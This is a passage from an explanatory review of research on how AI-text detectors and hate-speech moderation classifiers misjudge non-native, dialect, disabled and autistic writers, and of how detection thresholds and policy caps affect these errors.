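This also made the detectors easy to evade. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, then told it to rewrite them in more literary language. The detection rate dropped from as much as 100% to 13%.

The study was small, and its two groups differed in age and probably in topic as well as in first language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Later studies differ on how general the bias is. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites a test of sixteen systems in which essays by learners of English were still labelled machine-written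 more often.

### Commercial detectors and the policy cap

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free classifier based on the language model RoBERTa and trained to recognise GPT-2's output. The human-written texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020. The table gives the false-positive rates.

| Genre | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
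|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Blogs | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| News | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Novels | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 53% |
| Résumés | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |

These rates make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold separately for each genre, using the same passages they tested it on. But the commercial detectors also did well with a single threshold of 0.5 for every genre. GPTZero then flagged 0.7% of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and Pangram none, while RoBERTa flagged 95%. Short texts were harder, and among restaurant reviews of under 50 words, GPTZero flagged 3.3% and Pangram 2.5%.

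A threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on every detector's scale, or even for every genre. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose comparing detectors by means of a policy cap, which is the highest error rate an institution is willing to accept. A cap on false positives works like this:

1. Choose the cap, such as 0.5%, according to how much harm a false accusation would do.
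2. Run each detector on human text of the kind it will have to judge, and adjust its threshold until it flags no more than 0.5% of that text.
3. Compare the detectors' miss rates at those thresholds.

Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap on false positives without missing much more AI-written text. The other two commercial detectors did much better with a 1% cap. Under the strictest cap, 0.01%, Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models. However, 0.01% of 1,992 passages is a fifth of a passage, so meeting this cap only required zero false positives in the sample, which doesn't show that the true rate is as low as one in 10,000.

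A cap on a detector's false-positive rate limits only the average, so the rate for one group can be much higher. Jabarian and Imas report their main results by genre and length, not by the writer's first language, so a university with many foreign students would need to check separately whether the detector stays under the cap for them.

The false-positive rate per person can also exceed the rate per text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays written before ChatGPT as "AI", but applicants submit several essays, so the share of applicants with at least one false alarm was higher. The rates also rose when the researchers counted "mixed" labels (partly human, partly AI). With GPTZero, counting these labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false-positive rate per essay about tenfold. A college that investigates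 every essay with any sign of AI will therefore accuse many more honest applicants than one would expect from the detector's headline rate.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors. The human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, about one in ten of the fiction tested. Jabarian and Imas had found a false-positive rate of only 0.3% for the same company's detector on novels, so a detector with a low rate in one audit may have a higher rate in another.

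Epoch AI found low false-positive rates for well-known authors, who are unlikely to write like schoolchildren or people still learning the language. It used five passages from each author, so the passages were not fully independent, and even zero errors in 495 would be compatible with a small error rate. A modest effort to deceive was also enough to get some AI text past the detectors. The three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of AI text when the model had seen five samples of an author's work and imitated the style. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more.

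The detectors reached these results by different methods. GPTZero uses perplexity and how much it varies across the text, so a detector can use perplexity without flagging many published authors. Pangram's maker says its detector does not use perplexity. The company trains a classifier and repeatedly adds difficult human texts to the training data, especially those that earlier versions misclassified. This should work well for the kinds of writing the company has collected, and less reliably for others.

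### Limited vocabulary and grammatical errors

Liang and colleagues argued that non-native writers' text is predictable because they use a smaller range of words, and more common ones. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) tested whether this holds in Czech. They used a small Llama language model to measure the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They compared 450 essays by foreign students of Czech with 450 by Czech schoolchildren, and 29 essays by advanced learners with 29 by Czechs aged 16 to 18. They also ran the same measurement on Liang and colleagues' English essays.

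| Essays | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, advanced | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| English, from Liang and colleagues | 2.50 | 2.99 |

In Czech, the learners' text was more surprising than the native speakers', the reverse of the English result. The difference among advanced writers was too small to rule out chance.

Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, because the model usually gives common words a higher probability. Grammatical and spelling errors make it less predictable, because wrong endings and misspelt words are improbable. Suppose a 100-token essay has an average surprise of 2.5. If errors raise the surprise of ten of those tokens to 9, the average becomes 3.15, which is higher than the average for the American essays in the table. Czech words change their endings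 far more than English words do, so learners have more opportunities to get them wrong.

If AI-text detectors relied only on predictability, the writers most at risk would be those who have mastered the grammar but still have a limited vocabulary. A beginner's mistakes would offer some protection because they make text less predictable, though they could set off a prompt filter that flags surprising text.

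The researchers then tested three detectors on the same Czech essays. They built two of them, a simple classifier that uses word frequencies and a neural one called RobeCzech. The third was Plagramme, a commercial product. The table shows false-positive rates for non-native writers, then for native ones.

| Detector | Essays | Advanced essays |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 8.7% / 6.2% | 24.1% / 24.1% |
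| RobeCzech | 32.6% / 37.7% | 75.9% / 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% / 1.0% | 0% / 3.5% |

No detector was consistently worse for non-native writers. The evidence for advanced learners is limited because there were only 29 essays, so each accounts for about 3.4 percentage points, and Plagramme's 3.5% represents a single essay. The company gave the researchers access to an interface that is not normally public.

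An earlier version of RobeCzech had seemed clearly biased, flagging 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the Czech children's. But the children's files contained non-breaking spaces. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for the children rose to 58%, above the learners'. They suspect that the model had learned to associate rare tokens with human writing. An audit that compares two groups can end up measuring how somebody typed or stored the files.

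Among Liang and colleagues' English essays, Plagramme wrongly flagged 23% of the exam essays as AI-written and none of the American ones. This is a large improvement on the earlier 61%, but still nearly one exam essay in four. Predictability, the original explanation for the bias, does not seem to be the cause for this detector and these 91 exam essays, because Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with it.

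### Thirteen detectors on the same manuscripts

Comparing groups of writers always leaves some doubt about whether they wrote about the same things in the same style. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. The study used 135,389 texts by non-native writers of English, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, before and after a professional editor corrected them. The texts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers.

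The texts included 104,752 dated 2022 or earlier, so the researchers treated any flag on these as a false positive. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 100% across 13 detectors. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Signal | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | How high each token ranks among the model's guesses | 100% | 100% |
| Log-likelihood | Average log-probability of the tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% |
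| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Whether the wording is more probable than close alternatives | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | How predictability changes along the text | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Ratio of two models' scores | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the originals from the same years, such as 21.9% for MAGE and 75.8% for RADAR, but the overall pattern is the same.

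The editors' changes more than halved MAGE's false-positive rate but raised LastDE+'s by about seven percentage points. Since the author and the content stayed the same, the change in style must have caused these shifts. The shifts tended to be larger when the editor had changed more, but the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's shift.

The detectors that score raw predictability mostly rated the text as more machine-like after editing. This fits the Czech explanation, because correcting grammatical errors removes improbable tokens. An author who pays for proofreading may therefore get a more machine-like rating from one detector and a less machine-like one from another.

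### Why a ratio did better than raw predictability

The choice of threshold partly explains the rates close to 100%. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, their conversion flags any text with a perplexity below about 148. In the Czech study, which used a different language model, human texts had average perplexities of only about 10 to 32. Almost any fluent text falls below such a threshold, whoever wrote it.

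A better threshold would help, but no single value suits all kinds of writing. In the Czech study, human text from a large collection of news, fiction and non-fiction had an average surprise of 3.30, and AI-written imitations of it had 2.14. A threshold halfway between them, at 2.72, would flag about 98% of the AI text and less than 2% of the human text, assuming bell-shaped distributions. But thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, because academic summaries follow conventions that a language model predicts well. The same threshold would flag about 85% of those abstracts. The word-frequency detector flagged 80% of them, and was much more likely to flag an abstract than a text by a foreigner.

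Binoculars, the detector with almost no false positives in the manuscript study, reduces this problem by comparing a text's predictability with what would be normal for that kind of text. It uses two similar language models:

ratio = surprise of the actual words ÷ surprise expected in that context

The numerator measures how unpredictable the text's words are, on average, to one model. The denominator compares the two models' next-token predictions at every position and measures how unpredictable one model's predictions are, on average, to the other. Both numbers are low for a conventional abstract, but both may be high for a learner's error-filled essay because the odd wording also makes the next word harder to predict. AI-written text tends to have a low ratio because its words are more predictable than the context alone would suggest.

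| Text (invented figures) | Actual surprise | Expected surprise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis abstract by a person | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| Learner's essay | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.06 |
| AI-written article | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.80 |

A raw threshold that flags the article, such as 2.5, also flags the abstract, but a threshold of 0.9 on the ratio flags only the article.

The manuscript study included no AI-written text, so it shows that the ratio avoided false alarms but not that it could catch AI writing. A detector that never flagged anything would also have had a rate of 0%. Binoculars may have avoided false alarms only because the researchers set a cautious threshold for it, while their threshold for log-likelihood was far too loose. The study also included no native writers, so it measures how often detectors flag non-native writers but doesn't show whether they flag native writers less.

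### Dialect, disability and race

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, looked beyond first language to other traits of the writer. They work for Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. They ran four free detectors at their default thresholds on American school essays, blogs, news articles and short messages. They report the share of human text that each detector recognised as human, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus that share.

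| Human texts | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| Essays, other pupils | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| Essays, pupils with a disability | 19% | 81% | 35% | 74% |
| Essays, pupils without one | 16% | 63% | 34% | 85% |
| Messages, African American English | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Messages, Singaporean English | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
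| Messages, standard American English | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |

All four detectors flagged English learners more often than other pupils, but by two to eight percentage points, compared with 56 in Liang and colleagues' study. The gaps between dialects were much wider. E5-small flagged 3% of messages in standard American English, 29% in African American English and 65% in Singaporean English. It also flagged disabled pupils more often than others, while ZipPy flagged them less often.

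The kind of text could matter more than any of these traits. ZipPy flagged most of the essays and almost none of the messages. It measures how well a text compresses together with a sample of AI writing, and a short message contains too little repetition for this to work. A school that tested it on short answers would greatly underestimate how often it flags essays.

Desklib's highest flag rate was for the smallest racial group, American Indian and Alaska Native pupils. It flagged 35% of their essays, compared with 14% for white pupils and 13% for Black pupils. The group had only 184 essays, but its 21-point gap with white pupils is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures don't show what caused the gap.

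### Writers who are probably autistic

Some autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and several blame their formal or formulaic style. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) used 59,947 Reddit posts to test whether a detector flags autistic people's writing more often. They treated posts from 13 forums for autistic people as "likely-autistic" and compared them with posts from 12 popular forums. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the others.

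Detectors are less reliable on short texts, and the likely-autistic posts were shorter on average. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test with 33,216 posts, all cut to 300 words. The false-alarm rate was then 1.7% for the likely-autistic posts and 1.2% for the others, a difference of about five per 1,000 posts. After adjustment for features such as sentence length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the likely-autistic posts.

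The gap might come from topic, because the forums discussed different things. Predictability does not explain it, since the likely-autistic posts were, if anything, slightly harder for a language model to predict. Nobody verified who was autistic, and some people in the general forums certainly were. Chambers and Kelley suspect that this mixing hides a larger difference, which is plausible, but better group labels wouldn't remove any effect of topic. Some of the posts were also written after ChatGPT's release, so a few of the flags may have been correct.

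The choice of detector limits the result further. It belongs to the same family as the RoBERTa classifiers that flagged over 90% of human text in the manuscript study and in Jabarian and Imas's audit, all with a threshold of 0.5. Those researchers used different kinds of text and possibly different versions of the model. The model also returns two probabilities, one for "real" and one for "fake", so reading the wrong one would make a rate near zero look like one near 100%. Whatever the reason, a false-positive rate for this detector is hard to interpret without details of how somebody ran it.

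Chambers and Kelley also tried another free detection tool and got the same scores, to two decimal places, as from OpenAI's model. It may have been the same model under another name. So when two tools flag a student's work, both may be running the same model.

### Text that a machine has polished

Many people write a text themselves and then ask a language model to improve the English. In *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) report that their team had an AI model polish letters from a dermatology journal for readability. The letters came from authors in the United States and three Asian countries. Detectors flagged 75% to 85% of the polished letters, whatever the authors' language background. The detectors had classed 97% to 100% of the unpolished originals as human-written, according to Du and Koga (2025) in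 *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*.

Polishing had the opposite effect in Liang and colleagues' experiment, reducing the share of exam essays flagged from 61% to 12%. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Liang and colleagues asked for a native speaker's word choices, which made the text less predictable, while the letters were polished only for readability. The detectors and the polishing model probably differed too. Non-native writers who follow the advice to "run it through ChatGPT first" may now be falsely accused as a result, though it could once have protected them.

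Whether these flags are false positives depends on the journal's rules. The detector was right if the journal forbids any use of AI, but if the journal allows help with language, as many authors would expect, the detector wrongly flagged at least three-quarters of the polished letters. Non-native writers have more reason to use such help, so they could receive more flags even from a detector that was equally likely to flag anyone's unaided writing. Consistent with this, the dermatology team found that letters from the Asian countries were more likely to be flagged in 2024 than in 2020. Du and Koga point out, however, that an American address is a poor guide to an author's first language.

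*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* criticises fairness studies for looking only at traits of the writer, such as language and dialect, and argues that how a text was produced also matters. The results for edited manuscripts and polished letters support this. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools which permit tools like Grammarly could set a strict cap on false positives, so that light assistance is rarely flagged. The detector would then miss more text written entirely by AI.

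### One threshold for many writers

A university has to judge essays by students whose ordinary writing it may never have seen. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes this as a composite null hypothesis. The innocent explanation is that the student wrote the essay, but each student has a different distribution of writing, and the detector has no information about which one applies.

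Suppose a detector's scores for a typical student's essays follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for AI-written essays follow the same curve around an average of 4. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the typical student's essays and misses about 5% of the AI-written ones. Another student writes in a plain style, and their scores follow the same curve around an average of 1.5, so the detector flags 20% of their honest essays. To reduce this to 1%, the university would have to raise the threshold to 3.83, and the detector would then miss 43% of AI-written essays.

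The conflict nearly disappears if the detector's scores for human and AI text are further apart. If AI-written essays averaged 8, the higher threshold would miss almost none of them. The best commercial detectors seem to achieve a similar separation between published prose and AI text from plain prompts. The 23% in the Czech team's retest suggests that at least one commercial detector did not achieve it on learners' essays.

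Chambers and Kelley write that many major American and British universities now caution their staff against automated detectors, but they also cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. These accusations did not necessarily start with a detector, since teachers also rely on their own impressions.

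A student can find it hard to answer such an accusation because an AI-text detector gives only a score, while a plagiarism checker shows the source of a copied passage, which anyone can look up. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* recommends that institutions agree on how to use detectors instead of leaving the decision to each instructor.

Human review helps only if the reviewer is good at telling human text from AI text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites one study in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 articles, and another in which participants in a Japanese web survey recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. It also cites evidence that the label "AI" affects people's opinion of a text more than the text itself does. A reviewer who sees the detector's verdict before reading the essay may therefore repeat the detector's mistake.

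## Content moderation across dialects and languages

Content moderation classifiers learn to detect abusive posts from earlier posts that people labelled, so their mistakes often repeat mistakes the labellers made.

### How a dialect becomes a sign of abuse

Researchers train such a classifier by collecting posts, paying annotators to label each one as harmless or abusive, and adjusting a model until its outputs match the labels. The annotators usually see only the text and don't know who wrote it or for whom, so one who is unfamiliar with African American English may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult.

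Suppose 1,000 training posts contain a certain word, and only 100 are abusive. If annotators label those 100 correctly but also mark 300 of the other 900 as abusive, then 40% of the posts with the word carry the label "abusive" instead of 10%. A classifier trained on these posts matches the labels better if it treats the word as strong evidence of abuse. Testing it on more posts from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same mistake.

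How researchers collect posts can make this worse. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so they often search for posts containing terms from a list of hateful words. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes how this affected a widely used dataset that Davidson had helped to create. The search began with thousands of terms, but those common in African American English turned up more often on Twitter than the others, so the dataset contained too much of that dialect. Annotators labelled only 17% of its 24,783 tweets as neither hateful nor offensive, which left classifiers trained on it with few examples of the dialect in harmless use.

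Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, studied which tweets annotators had marked as abusive in another large dataset. They used a program to sort 75,023 tweets into 30 topics. One topic, mostly casual cursing, was strongly associated with both African American English and the label "abusive". Its typical tweets included a complaint about Mississippi, and it wasn't clear that their writers meant to abuse anybody. A second cursing topic, with more personal attacks and pornography, was less common in tweets that were probably in African American English.

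### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced bias against African American English from human labels to the classifiers trained on them. They used two datasets, Davidson and Founta, named after their first authors. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned which words are typical of African American English and of "white-aligned" English from 60 million tweets, matched by location to census data. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more often annotators had labelled it offensive in the Davidson dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the Founta dataset (0.35).

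They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the Davidson classifier labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. Annotators had labelled some of these tweets "hate speech" instead, so not all were harmless. For the label "abusive", the Founta classifier had false-positive rates of 26.0% for tweets in African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned ones. These rates probably understate the gap, because if an annotator had wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, the test counted the classifier's identical mistake as correct.

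The Davidson classifier had higher overall accuracy on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive and the classifier agreed. A developer who compared only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the classifier worked better for speakers of the dialect.

The difference also appeared in tweets from outside the training data. Among tweets by users who had reported their race in a survey, the Davidson classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive when its author was African American as when its author was white. These tweets had no labels for offensiveness, so attributing the difference to bias means assuming that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

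Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing more about the writer changed annotators' judgements. They gave 1,351 tweets to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and five workers judged each tweet in each of three conditions. In the first, workers saw only the tweet. In the second, they were also told its likely dialect and asked to treat that as a clue to the writer's race. In the third, they were asked to consider the writer's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers called the tweets in African American English offensive.

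| Information given | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Mentioning the dialect removed more than a fifth of the "offensive to anyone" labels. It had no statistically significant effect on whether workers were offended themselves, but mentioning race did. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't establish which labels were right, but it shows that annotators label the same text differently depending on what they know about the writer, information a classifier usually lacks.

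### Five datasets and one word

Davidson and colleagues asked whether the problem was confined to a few datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets, then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black Americans (1.1 million tweets) or white Americans (14.5 million). The table gives the share of tweets that each classifier gave a negative label.

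| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Feminist and anti-racism activists, chosen for their expertise, annotated the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets about twice as often as white-aligned ones. The only label that any classifier gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism", which the Waseem and Hovy classifier assigned to at most 0.3% of either group.

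These are flag rates rather than false-positive rates, because nobody had checked how many of the tweets were abusive. Founta et al. estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Even if 3% of black-aligned tweets were abusive and the Founta classifier caught them all, only about 17% of the black-aligned tweets it labelled abusive would be correctly labelled.

The groups also use some words at different rates. A variant of the n-word ending in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues repeated the test on only the tweets that contained it, expecting a good classifier to give harsher labels to the white-aligned tweets. The Davidson and Founta classifiers did label white-aligned tweets hateful slightly more often, but they gave some negative label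 to more than 99% of the tweets in both groups. If one group uses a word 15 times as often as another, a classifier that treats the word the same way whoever writes it will still flag that group 15 times as often for it.

Even among tweets containing the same common sexist insult, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hateful, so word frequencies did not explain the whole difference. Other features of the dialect or other keywords may have contributed. The dialect model could also exaggerate the differences, because it may identify black-aligned writers partly by the words that the classifiers treat as abusive.

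### Reclaimed slurs and ordinary swearing

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use, as many gay people have with "queer". *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested how classifiers handle such words. The researchers interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and used the interviews and earlier research to write 29 sets of short test sentences, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers kept only those that at least four annotators labelled as intended, which left 3,728 sentences.

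They ran four classifiers on these sentences. Two were copies of BERT, a language model from Google, trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets. The others were commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of sentences each classified correctly.

| Sentences | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs used as attacks | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
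| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hate with swearing | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |

Three of the classifiers distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing well, so they could learn that a rude word has more than one use. The fourth, SiftNinja, correctly passed every example of harmless swearing, but this is weak evidence that it could tell the difference, because it also let through 91% of all hateful sentences. Yet it flagged four out of five reclaimed slurs. All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as slurs used as attacks, though the two sets probably contained a different mix of words.

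The likely reason is the training data. People often swear harmlessly, so any large dataset has plenty of examples. Friendly uses of a slur are rarer and occur mostly within one community. Results for individual words support this explanation. The BERT model trained on the Davidson dataset correctly passed 17 of 19 harmless sentences containing the "-a" variant of the n-word, while the one trained on the Founta dataset passed none. For "queer", the Davidson model passed none of 15 and the Founta model passed 11. Since the two models had the same design, the difference almost certainly came from their training data.

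HateCheck contains only 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, and the researchers made them up, so its percentages don't predict how often a platform removes such posts. The sentences are also all in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the test to ten other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### Five systems in eleven languages

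*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used both test collections to examine newer systems, and argues that moderation should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains. HateCheck has sentences that share a word but differ in function, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." Even identical messages can differ in function. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" may come from an adult stranger grooming a child or from an older sister planning a surprise present, and only the context distinguishes them.

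They tested five openly available systems:

- HurtLex, a list of offensive words, which flags any sentence containing one
- a toxicity classifier trained on fourteen languages
- a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content
- PolyGuard, a similar model trained on seventeen languages, including all those in the test

Each system had to distinguish implicitly hateful sentences from harmless ones that shared features with hate. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or open insults, but might claim, for example, that a group belongs in a zoo. The harmless ones mentioned a minority, quoted an insult to condemn it, or used harmless swearing. Each language had about 140 hateful sentences and 880 to 970 harmless ones, but the Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard models were tested on only a sample of the harmless ones in most languages. The hateful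 and harmless sentences were not matched in pairs like the "queer" examples, so the test measures how well systems distinguish function from wording only across whole sets.

The systems were compared with the native speakers who had checked the sentences when the collections were built. The speakers' score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a person labelled correctly. The systems' score is AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one. The word list doesn't give sentences scores that can be ranked, so its column shows balanced accuracy instead. In every column, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

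| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard, large | Qwen3Guard, small | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
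| Hindi | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than the native speakers by 6 to 55 percentage points, more than chance would explain. Three of the four exceptions were the Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard models in French, where the native speakers were unusually easy to match because they had themselves labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which came very close to a clear shortfall.

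Larger models helped in most languages. In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. In Arabic and Hindi the AUC hardly changed, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened.

Newer models, at least small ones, still wrongly flag reclaimed slurs. The small Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs in the English collection and about 65% of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it.

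These results don't predict error rates on a real platform. The harmless sentences were difficult by design, and Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are designed to check requests to AI models, not social media posts. On the other hand, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have been trained on its sentences, which would make them look better than they are.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they published their code and results. The study supports their criticism of existing systems, but they did not test whether a system designed to recognise harmful behaviour would do better.

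### When a low false-positive rate means poor protection

The Hindi results show why a monitor's false positive rate can be misleading when reported without its miss rate. The table gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful sentences missed.

| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 51.8% / 42.1% | 41.3% / 15.0% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
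| Polish | 13.6% / 85.0% | 40.7% / 45.7% | 43.5% / 42.1% | 31.1% / 18.6% | 63.9% / 2.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi | 0% / 100% | 57.7% / 18.6% | 22.7% / 72.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The Hindi sentences use the Latin alphabet, as a lot of informal Hindi online does, but the word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the language's usual script. The list therefore matched nothing, so its false-positive rate was zero and its miss rate was 100%. The Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, and missed more hateful ones. Four of the five systems thus often failed to recognise hate directed at Hindi speakers, yet an auditor who counted only false positives would conclude that they treated Hindi speakers most fairly. The classifier missed only 18.6%,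 so it was possible to detect hate in Latin-script Hindi.

A moderation system can also make both errors, flagging harmless text and missing hate, more often in one language than in others. PolyGuard flagged a larger share of harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi, so changing the threshold could not fix both problems.

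The toxicity classifier applied the same threshold of 0.5 to French and Portuguese, although its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It flagged 42% of the harmless French sentences and 58% of the harmless Portuguese ones, and it missed 54% of the hateful French sentences and 25% of the hateful Portuguese ones. A separate threshold for each language could even out these error rates, but it could not make the classifier better at telling hate from harmless speech. The study also proposes statistics for deciding whether such gaps between languages are larger than chance would explain.

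### Account removals at Meta

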